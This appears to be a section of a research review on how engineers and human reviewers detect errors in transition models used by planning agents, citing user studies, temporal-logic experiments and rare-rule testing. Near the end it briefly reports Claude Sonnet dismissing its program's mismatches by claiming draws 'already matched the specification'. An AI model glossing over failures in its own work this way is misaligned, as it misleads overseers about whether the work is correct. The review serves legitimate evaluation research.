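Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues also asked seven graduate students to write rules. The students had all taken a reinforcement learning course but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could.

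They wrote 126 rules. Of these, 98 were sound, meaning that they followed from the game's own rules and any violation was a real error. Another 12 usually hold, so a violation would be worth investigating. One of these 12 was that if a player has banelings and the opponent hasn't bought immortals, which beat banelings, the opponent's base should lose health. The other 16 rules were wrong. A wrong rule flags correct predictions as errors, so someone should check each rule before an engineer acts on its results.

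About two-thirds of the 110 usable rules were original rather than variations on examples the students had seen. The most common group concerned wins and losses, such as rules that flag a predicted chance of winning in a lane where the agent's base has already fallen. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about whether quantities stayed within their limits, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 categories the researchers identified. The students also tended to repeat a rule for the other lane or player, which software could do for them.

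This study had no comparison group and no list of known bugs, so it doesn't provide a recall figure to compare with the 23% from the review experiment. It does suggest that people with some training can write mostly correct rules for an unfamiliar game within two hours.

Query rules are good at finding impossible predictions, but many errors involve only possible outcomes. The rule "battery never exceeds 4", for example, would expose the faulty program that charges the battery to 6 units, once a search tree includes charging with 3 units left. No such rule would expose a skid probability of 0.05 where the true value is 0.2, because a skid and a safe trip are both allowed. To find that error, the cart's engineers would have to compare many predictions with what happened on real trips.

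The method also needs states with named parts, which rules out agents such as MuZero that plan with latent states. It doesn't need a readable transition model, but having one could make the check stronger. If the model is a program that changes a base's health only by subtracting damage, and damage is never negative, then health can't rise in any state, whereas checking the database can rule out a rise only in the predictions it contains.

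### Explanations drawn from a model

Other researchers have used models to explain an agent's behaviour and then tested what people learned from the explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) studied a model-free agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft 2. A person drew a graph showing which quantities affect which others, and the system learned an equation for each link while the agent trained. The researchers call the result an action-influence model.

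The answer to a question such as "Why didn't you build barracks?" comes from comparing two chains of causes in the model. Supply depots and barracks both lead to more troops, which lead to destroyed enemy units and buildings. If the agent has one supply depot and the equations give three as the best number at that point, the answer is that it built a supply depot because it needed more of them to destroy the enemy's units and buildings.

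The researchers divided 120 people evenly among four conditions. Everyone watched clips of the agent playing, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
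| Causal, main links only | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
| Names of the relevant quantities | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

The shorter causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation, by roughly one extra correct prediction out of eight, but the more detailed ones were not significantly better. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between conditions. Predicting what an agent will do is useful to a reviewer, but nobody in this experiment had to find an error, and a person can correctly predict that an agent will do something foolish.

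*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 70 people that came closer to a search for faults. The researchers added a second model to DreamerV3 that learns from the same recordings as the transition model, but in reverse order, so it predicts what came before an action. If a person asks why the agent didn't take some other action, the system can produce an image of the situation in which the agent would have taken it.

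Participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a game world where the ingredients might include lava or milk straight from a cow. In each of four scenarios, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object after training. Participants chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and a description of what had happened to it. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected.

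| What had changed | With expected images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with the extra images took no longer and reported a lower workload. They also reported more trust in the system, although the agent had failed in every scenario they saw.

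These results are much better than the 23% in Tug of War, but the task was easier. Each scenario had one fault, and participants chose their answer from a list. The faults were also changes to the world, not errors in the transition model. Singh and colleagues had trained the agents in a world that never changed so that any change would disrupt their behavior, and the images accurately showed the world before the change. The experiment still supports showing people an expected state next to the real one, and a reviewer could compare a transition model's predictions with real states in the same way.

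(The fault can also lie in the execution of an action, for example if a cart's brake fails. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, propose finding such faults automatically and provide recorded failures from seven standard tasks for testing the methods.)

### More confident, no more accurate

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested a type of explanation that seems even more helpful, because it shows how the agent could have avoided a failure. Given a car crash in a driving simulator, the algorithm searches for a different sequence of actions that would have prevented it. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still work if the other cars behave somewhat differently. The algorithm runs these alternatives in the simulator itself, so it doesn't depend on a learned transition model.

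Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations. Half of them saw the alternative actions. The other half saw only which past action to change. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations:

| | Saw alternative actions | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The alternatives did not significantly affect accuracy, but people who saw them were significantly more confident that they understood the agent. They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. A team that chose its inspection tools by asking reviewers which they preferred would therefore have picked the longer explanation, with no significant gain in accuracy.

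Both groups received some explanation, so this result doesn't show that explanations are useless. Gajcin and Dusparic, like Madumal and colleagues, also took the explanations away before the test, so they measured what people had learned about the agent. In the coffee and Tug of War experiments, people could see the predictions while they looked for the fault, as an engineer would when checking safety before deployment. The null result is therefore less discouraging for inspection than it first appears, but it is a good reason to measure how many errors people find instead of asking how well they think they understand.

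### A procedure, and how far to trust it

Taken together, these experiments favour something like this:

1. Pick decisions where the estimated outcome suddenly drops or varies widely between actions. Add some at random, including decisions from successful runs.
2. Ask reviewers to write down what they expect before they see the model's prediction.
3. Have them go through the search tree one row at a time, with the predicted and actual states side by side where both exist. They should count things, and note what is wrong, why, and what should change.
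4. Turn each confirmed error into a query rule, have a second person check the rule, and run it on every stored tree.
5. Run all the rules again whenever someone retrains the model.

None of the experiments tested these steps together. The structured review in the third step has the best evidence. The random decisions in the first step are an untested addition. They are meant to correct a weakness in the Tug of War studies, which looked for errors mainly in games the agent had lost. Before deployment there may be no failures to inspect, and errors in successful runs can be just as serious if the agent was lucky.

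Using several reviewers should help. If each had an independent 23% chance of finding each bug, five reviewers would find about 73% of the bugs (1 − 0.77⁵). The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same subtle bugs. The participants in that experiment also knew that the agent would lose and that there were problems to find. A reviewer who expects the model to be fine may well look less carefully.

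The samples were small (five builders in one study and seven students in another), and all the Tug of War results come from one research group and one game. The rules of that game are exact and fit on a page. A warehouse has few rules as firm as "damage is permanent", so a larger share of the errors in a warehouse model will be wrong probabilities, such as the chance of a skid, rather than broken rules, such as a damaged base healing.

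Stored search trees also contain only situations the agent has met or considered. If the warehouse installs a ramp next month, this month's trees won't include it, so they could pass every rule even if the model wrongly predicts that a loaded cart stops as quickly on a slope as on flat ground.

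## How well people judge formal rules and transparent models

People can use a rule or an equation to judge situations that no search tree contains, provided they can work out what it implies. For example, the rule "always keep two metres from people" and an equation for braking distance both apply to a ramp that the warehouse hasn't built yet, which stored predictions can't include. Several experiments have tested how well people work out such implications, but most used safety requirements or price formulas, not learned transition models, so their results apply only where the reader's task is similar.

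### Does this rule guarantee success?

Signal temporal logic extends linear temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits. Suppose the staff want the cart to deliver its box within ten steps and never come within 2 metres of a person. An engineer writes this, where d is the distance to the nearest person:

```
F[0,10](at_bay)  ∧  G[0,8](d > 2)
```

The first part of the rule requires the cart to be at the bay at some point in steps 0 to 10. The second requires d to stay above 2 from step 0 to step 8. The rule therefore permits a ten-step trip in which the cart brushes past someone at step 9. A reader might miss this and approve the rule after imagining only a normal four-step trip, which satisfies both parts. The reader has to consider every trip the rule permits to judge it correctly.

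In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge 30 cases each of whether a formal specification guaranteed a win in a small capture-the-flag game. Participants saw a map of the game and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

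Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored 33%. Approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants approved specifications more often than not, both when they were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is more harmful than wrongly rejecting one, because the faulty specification goes into use.

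Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with these methods had a correlation of only 0.28 with higher scores. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English.

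Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret such specifications. Three cited relevant social science, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to help people judge specifications by making them work through examples. The 55 participants had to decide whether a specification guaranteed that a player would reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Before answering, two groups had to draw trajectories on the map, either three winning ones to approve the specification or one losing one to reject it. For one of these groups, software also checked whether each trajectory obeyed the specification.

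| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is not clearly better than the 45% in the first experiment, because there were only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%. Participants did not tend to approve invalid specifications this time.

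Drawing three winning trajectories may have helped so little because it doesn't show that every trajectory wins. When a specification was invalid, participants drew the trajectories correctly more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A reader who looked for the worst trip that the cart's rule permits would soon arrive at step 9. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find such edge cases and show them to people.

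Neither experiment involved a transition model. A single prediction from a deterministic model is easier to check than a specification, because the model gives one outcome for each state and action. But to decide whether a model is safe to plan with, a person has to consider every sequence of actions the planner might choose, which is much like considering every plan a specification permits.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

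People also misread logical formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) started studying this after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups did worse when writing formulas from English, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

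Here are three of the misreadings, transferred to the cart. The operator U means "until".

| Formula | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| wet → slow | Whenever the floor is wet, the cart drives slowly | If the floor is wet at the first step, the cart drives slowly at that step |
| slow U dry | The cart drives slowly while the floor is wet, which may be forever | The floor does become dry at some point, and the cart drives slowly until then |
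| slow U dry | The cart must stop driving slowly once the floor is dry | Once the floor is dry, the cart may drive at any speed |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the first row. This could be dangerous, because verification software checks the formula exactly as the engineer wrote it, and so would accept a cart that sets off slowly and then speeds through a puddle.

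People read formulas better than they write them, which is mildly encouraging because when an algorithm learns the rules, people only have to read them. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data, they again found signs that people have more trouble recognizing a violation than a match. A transition model written as equations or ordinary code contains no temporal operators, so these misreadings are mainly a risk when people read the requirements that engineers check the model against.

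### Seeing the formula, missing the mistake

The largest experiments on transparent models are the four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). A total of 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate what apartments in New York had sold for. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. One version of the formula had eight features, and the other had only two, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

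People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it badly, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Everyone could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and could lower their own estimate accordingly:

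| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800, in two halves | No warning | People corrected it less |
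| | | Warning about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, arguing that people busy with the formula's numbers failed to notice the strange layout. Anchoring is another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula could guess the inflated price and may then have stayed close to it. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning fits the overload account, but this evidence is indirect because a warning would help people who missed the layout for any reason.

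These participants were members of the public checking one prediction at a time, and the model had no actions or future states. An engineer auditing a transition model instead has to find the inputs where the model will fail. The study offers a little evidence that transparency helps with this. The researchers designed the strange apartments by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

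An engineer could use the formula in the same way to choose test cases, then hide it while judging the model's predictions for those cases. The third experiment also supports asking people for their own prediction first, as the review procedure for search trees does.

### Did the result hold up elsewhere?

The second experiment replicated the first, but the same researchers ran both. The closest test by other researchers is *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), which used a different task. Dinu and colleagues showed 796 people bar charts of the features that mattered most to two models of Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York, where the test took place, and the other on listings in Los Angeles.

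People chose correctly 51% and 54% of the time with charts of two kinds of simple linear model, and 55% of the time with random bars that contained no information. The number of features made no detectable difference. These results cast doubt on the idea that simple models help people judge quality, but they don't test the overload result, because nobody had to correct a wrong prediction.

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) found in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much, and that the degree of overreliance varies between models that seem equally interpretable. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two equivalent forms, as logical rules and as a points score. People relied more on the score and made more costly errors with it. When the score had awkward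 decimal coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the rules, so they may check a model too little when its form looks easy.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), however, participants had a slightly lower average error when they could see inside the model (109 against 116), though the difference was not significant. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations sometimes help. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists three studies of whether people with explanations could spot a model's wrong decisions. One found a high detection rate, one found a rate of about 50%, and one found that explanations made people worse at it. Transparency evidently doesn't always do harm, but a team can't assume it helps without testing it on its own reviewers.

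Format can matter even when the content is identical. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people the policy of a simulated car as a small decision tree, a program or one of two English texts. People with the tree predicted 1.1 to 1.3 more of the car's four manoeuvres correctly than people with the texts, after adjusting for how well they had predicted before seeing the policy. Yet participants rated the simplified English text as more useful than the tree. This task is closer to reinforcement learning than predicting apartment prices is, but participants predicted what the policy would do and didn't look for errors in it.

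### Judging examples instead of formulas

If people struggle to see what a formula implies, software can work out the implications and ask about those. PICK, a tool from 2026, does this for formulas that a language model writes from a description in English. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe how it works:

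1. The language model writes several candidate formulas, typically about four, and PICK groups those that mean the same thing.
2. PICK generates two concrete scenarios on which the remaining candidates disagree.
3. The person accepts or rejects each scenario, or answers "unsure".
4. Accepting a scenario gives an upvote to every candidate that allows it and a downvote to every candidate that forbids it. Rejecting a scenario gives a downvote to every candidate that allows it.
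5. A candidate with two downvotes drops out. PICK repeats the process until one candidate with enough upvotes remains, or none do.

Suppose the staff ask for a rule that the cart should drive slowly whenever the floor is wet, and the language model offers three formulas. Here is how four trips would separate them:

| Trip | Answer | wet → slow | G(wet → slow) | G(slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and fast, then wet and slow | Accept | Upvote | Upvote | Downvote |
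| Wet and slow, then wet and fast | Reject | Downvote | – | – |
| Dry and slow, then wet and fast | Reject | Downvote, **out** | – | – |
| Dry and fast throughout | Accept | – | Upvote | Downvote, **out** |

Only the second formula remains, and it is correct. The person didn't have to know what G means or notice that the first formula lacked it.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on three formal languages. Regular expressions describe which strings of text are acceptable, such as valid dates. Access-control policies state who may view or change what. The third language was linear temporal logic. For the first two, 50 people in each group either picked a formula directly from the list of candidates or used PICK, with the list visible or hidden. The table shows average accuracy across the problems:

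| Language | Without PICK | PICK, formulas visible | PICK, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (four problems) | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Access-control policies (three problems) | 44% | 65% | 67% |
| Linear temporal logic (three problems) | 43% and 44%, from earlier studies | – | 56% |

PICK's averages were higher for all three languages, but the gain varied between problems. For one regular expression, accuracy rose from 22% to 60% with the formulas visible and 72% with them hidden. For another, it rose only from 50% to 58%, which was not significant. Once people had good examples to judge, seeing the formulas as well made no significant difference on any problem.

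In the problem about dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the people who chose from the list rejected all four, compared with about two-thirds of PICK users. This is probably the most valuable result for safety, since a language model may offer only faulty rules. It may somewhat overstate how much PICK helps, however, because PICK users were also more likely to reject every access-control policy, including the correct one. That mistake wastes time but doesn't put a faulty policy into use.

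The comparison for temporal logic is weaker. Its baseline comes from earlier studies, including the one by Greenman and colleagues, in which people trained in the logic wrote their own formulas. PICK's users needed no training in the logic and only had to judge sequences of coloured lights. PICK was significantly better on only one of the three problems, in which a red light comes on exactly once.

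PICK needs a language in which software can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, and no software can decide this for programs in general. A simpler version could still work for code world models. Software could run several drafts on many states and show people the cases where the drafts give different results. For example, the cart program that always adds 3 units of charge would give the same result as a correct draft when the cart has 1 unit, but a different result when it has 3, so the software would show people the case of charging at 3.

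Two kinds of error would go undetected. If every draft ignores people in the aisle, the drafts don't differ in how they treat people, so the software generates no question about them. A wrong skid probability would also be missed, as it is with query rules.

### Reviewing code that a language model wrote

Software teams now review AI-written code every day, a task similar to checking a code world model. Their experience should show how well people could check such a model, but several recent studies measured other things.

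*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written patches responding to their comments. They felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. Collapsing the patches for reviewers, while still showing them to the code's authors, removed the delay. In an experiment with over 200 engineers, reported in *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025), an AI review assistant significantly shortened reviews. Neither result shows how many bugs people caught, since reviewers might take longer because they are being more careful, or finish sooner because they leave the checking to the assistant.

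Some developers doubt that people can find certain bugs by reading code. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events, as "borderline impossible to catch on the fly". Some tools therefore try to direct reviewers' attention. The one described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) points them to particular regions of a changed file, based on the kinds of concern that reviewers have acted on before. Among the studies here, PICK's control group comes closest to measuring how well people judge generated code. Its participants judged regular expressions and chose correctly 40% of the time. However, the expressions were only a line or two long, and Prasad and colleagues wrote some of the wrong ones by hand.

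*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) measured how many planted bugs the reviewers found, but the reviewers were AI models, not people. Each experiment used only five short functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days, where industry convention uses the actual number of days in the period. The code was tidy and the logic sound, so nothing looked wrong to a reviewer who didn't know the convention. Prewritten test scenarios targeted each bug exactly, so the design guaranteed that they would succeed.

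Human reviewers who didn't know the cart's battery would face the same obstacle with the line `battery + 3`.

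## Testing a transition model where the planner will use it

Testing would expose the cart's faulty line `battery + 3` only if a test trip triggered the error. Engineers usually test a transition model on recorded steps and report its average accuracy, which depends mostly on common situations. But a planner may base its choice on a rare one.

Suppose the cart can take ten routes to the bay. Nine have a true return of 7, and the model predicts them correctly. The tenth has a true return of 3, but the model predicts 9. The model is right for nine of the ten routes, yet the planner picks the tenth every time. If the model had predicted −3 instead, the planner would have taken another route and lost nothing. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return therefore tends to pick plans whose return the model overestimates.

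### Model exploitation and objective mismatch

Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to control research of the 1990s and the phrase to 2018 and 2019. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a learned model of a video game and warned that such agents can easily find policies that work only in the model. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes a model in which the fireballs the player must dodge never formed. Any policy got a perfect score there most of the time, but did worse than random actions in the real game.

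*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the related problem of training a transition model for accurate predictions when its users want good decisions. The researchers adjusted only the last layer of a neural model of a pole balanced on a cart, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse without making the predictions worse. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the predictions became slightly more accurate. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed remedies into a taxonomy.

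*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies. Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also proves a limit on their size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes for every state and action, then the model can't rank one policy more than 0.83 above another that is really better by more than 0.83. The highest possible return in this case is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to about 50 out of 100. A model error that is harmless to a short-sighted planner can therefore be serious for one that looks further ahead.

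### Equal accuracy, unequal plans

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared transition models with similar total error. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Its state had twelve numbers, six of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers added noise to the true transitions, either mostly to the relevant numbers or only to the irrelevant ones. Two of the models differed by 1% in total error, but the planner reached the goal in 97% of attempts with one and 37% with the other.

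A neural model trained on random actions had few examples of picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", where the true value was 1 and opening the door required at least 0.5. The planner never reached the goal with this model, but it did so 97% of the time with noisy models whose total error matched.

Among the noisy models, measuring error only on the six relevant variables predicted success much better. This did not work for the seven models learned from data, where the model with the lowest error on those variables succeeded only 4% of the time. A simple list of the relevant variables worked as well as exact weights for ranking the noisy models, while estimating relevance from data failed. A person can write such a list only if the variables have names.

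Average accuracy is sometimes a good guide to how well a model will work for planning. Bai and Xiong found that programs with lower error on held-back data led to better planning on three of their four tasks, the exception being pushing a T-shaped block. In an extreme counterexample, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel, and the least accurate one succeeded in 80% of long tasks, against 14% and 26% for the others. That version also differed in how much history it received, which may explain the result.

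A single well-chosen test can reveal an error that doesn't show up in an average. Bai and Xiong placed an agent beside the interior wall of their door task and had it push into the wall five times. None of the 48 candidate programs modeled the wall, and 43 of them moved the agent through it on every push.

### A game with one rule missing

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín measured how much harm a missing rule can do. He used a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, in which players try to capture the opponent's general. He added a tie-break rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more material wins.

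The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%, because random players usually lose a general early. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of the games between players that plan ahead. That may be too high, since in a smaller measurement with less search, only 27.5% of such games reached the move limit. Rules that matter much more in planned play than in random play were hard to find. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected planned play also decided at least 12% of random games, so a modest number of random tests would have caught a model that lacked the rule.

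A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then wrote the game as a program from the rules without the tie-break and about 40 random games. A program passed if it predicted every recorded step correctly. In 10 of 20 attempts, the tie-break had decided at least one recorded game, and none of those programs passed. Nine of the other ten did. The programs that passed then served as the transition model for a planner, which played against the same planner using the true game. Draws count as half a win:

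| The planner's model | Programs that passed | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| True game | – | 49.5% |
| Hand-written copy without the tie-break | – | 40.4% |
| Generated from rules without the tie-break | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
| Generated from the full rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

The study's main result is the 40.4% from the hand-written copy. That copy differs from the true game only in the tie-break, so the comparison isolates the performance lost to one missing rule, 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). The generated programs did worse, probably because they had other flaws.

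The faulty model was right at least 98% of the time even on the positions the planner visited. An engineer who tested it on those positions but looked only at the percentage might still have approved it.

### How many random games are enough?

Let the rarity r be the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule. One game then fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, N of them all fail to trigger it with probability (1 − r)^N, and in that case the faulty program passes. Multiplying by the play cost, the loss in win rate caused by the missing rule, gives the expected harm:

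```
expected harm = play cost × (1 - rarity)^N
```

With the play cost of 0.091 from the hand-written copy:

| Random test games | Rarity 2.5% | Rarity 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.033 |

Testing on a hundred games removes almost all the harm from the more common rule but very little from the rarer one. To have a 95% chance of triggering a rule at least once, an engineer needs about 120 games if the rule comes up in 2.5% of games, and about 3,000 if it comes up in 0.1%. Replaying the same 40 games after every repair doesn't increase N, because only new games count.

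The formula gives the expected harm, before testing, from a program that lacks the rule. Once such a program has passed, its users bear the full play cost. The formula covers only one missing rule and does not give the probability that a program lacks one. Aguilar Martín proves the part about missed tests but measures the play cost, which depends on the planner and the opponent. He also notes that the formula leaves out the harm that arises when the recorded games contain the rule but the language model still fails to write it.

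The formula also assumes that a single game that triggers the fault is enough to expose it. This is true when a rule has a definite outcome, but not when the fault is a wrong probability, such as the cart's chance of skidding. A companion paper, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), extends the formula to continuous code world models.

### Why more examples did not restore the rule

If no recorded game triggers the tie-break, programs with and without it make identical predictions on every recorded step, so no learner could tell from those games which program is right.

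Examples of the rule didn't help either. Aguilar Martín gave the language model 54 real transitions that involved the tie-break, and it still left the rule out. With 120 constructed examples, many of them unreachable in real play, the larger of two GPT-5.4 models produced a program that was right on only 0.4% of steps. But when he stated the rule in words, the smaller model wrote it correctly at once.

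A larger experiment gave the same result as these single attempts. All 120 programs lacked the tie-break rule, even though most of the attempts had received new random games after each failure. Aguilar Martín then found that his error messages had been cut off at 200 characters and never showed the expected result, so the language model had hardly seen the rule. He corrected the messages and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine had almost everything else right.

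The language models apparently relied more on the written rules than on the recordings. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet reviewed the positions its program got wrong and concluded that calling them draws "already matched the specification". Language models can learn some unfamiliar rules from experience, as WorldCoder did with the teleporters in Sokoban. Aguilar Martín tested only a few models and left open whether stronger ones would recover the rule.

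The choice of examples may matter more than their number. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write a small simulator of a software project. A program written from the rules got every test case right, while one written only from recordings of random actions got 43% right, and larger models did no better with the recordings. In a separate experiment, an algorithm had to identify the true rules among 108 candidates. It needed 11.2 steps on average when it chose actions for which the remaining candidates predicted different results. With random actions, it never identified the true rules within its budget for two of the five rule sets tested.

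### Test games from a trusted planner

A transition model should also be tested where the planner will use it. Aguilar Martín tried two targeted tests on Beacon, a game he designed to defeat random testing. Each player has a hidden type, and on each of eight turns only one move is safe for that type. Any other move loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which the earlier moves reveal. Players who plan always reach this guessing stage, while random players reach it about once in 65,536 games.

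One test used a function that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final guess and then reverses it. The function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. A planner using it then lost all 1,200 of its games, although two players with the correct function always draw.

| Test | Checks | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 8,156 | 0 |
| 1,999 random games and one by a trusted planner | 8,190 | 4 |
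| Limited search for counterexamples | 34 | 2 |

The trusted planner used the true rules, so it reached the final guess in its single game. The search, which needed no planner, explored the true game by following each line of play as deep as it could. It compared the function's outputs with the correct ones and found the fault after 17 states. Beacon is unusually easy to search this way because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows quickly, so a limited search that finds no fault is only weak evidence that the function is correct.

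Aguilar Martín tried these two tests only on Beacon, where the fault lay in inferring a hidden type, not in predicting the next state. The chess-like game also provides some evidence. When he added games from competent play to the test, the accuracy of a program without the tie-break fell from 100% to 99.96%. A test that allows no mismatches would reject that program, but the drop would look negligible in a report of average accuracy.

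He let only the trusted planner choose the test positions, so that a faulty model could not bias the test away from its own errors. This is a sensible precaution, but it can miss errors that make a bad plan look good. In the example with ten routes, a trusted planner would never take the tenth, but a planner using the faulty model always would. A thorough test therefore needs trips chosen by each planner.

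For both kinds of trip, the predictions must be compared with something, either a trusted simulator or real driving in the case of a warehouse. Some agents make the comparison while they act. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent playing unfamiliar puzzle games compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a similar agent that uses such a failure as an example for repairing its program. Checking during action tests the model where the planner relies on it, but finds an error only after the agent has acted. The cart's first mismatch might be a skid into the racking, so its first real trips should be slow and supervised.

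### Planning with a program or with a language model's predictions

Schwoebel and colleagues compared planners in their simulated software project. The score after 12 steps was the amount of work shipped, minus the number of bugs and half of the "technical debt":

| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning with the true simulator | 7.5 |
| Planning with a verified program | 7.5 |
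| Simple rule of thumb, no model | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model's own predictions | 0.0 |

The program did as well as the true simulator because it made the same predictions. Using the language model's predictions was worse than having no model, but the comparison was not quite even. When the system couldn't parse a reply, it assumed that nothing had changed, so some of the poor score may come from badly formatted answers. Schwoebel and colleagues did not separate these from wrong predictions. The planner using the language model also looked two steps ahead instead of three, because each episode took 86 seconds instead of 0.03.

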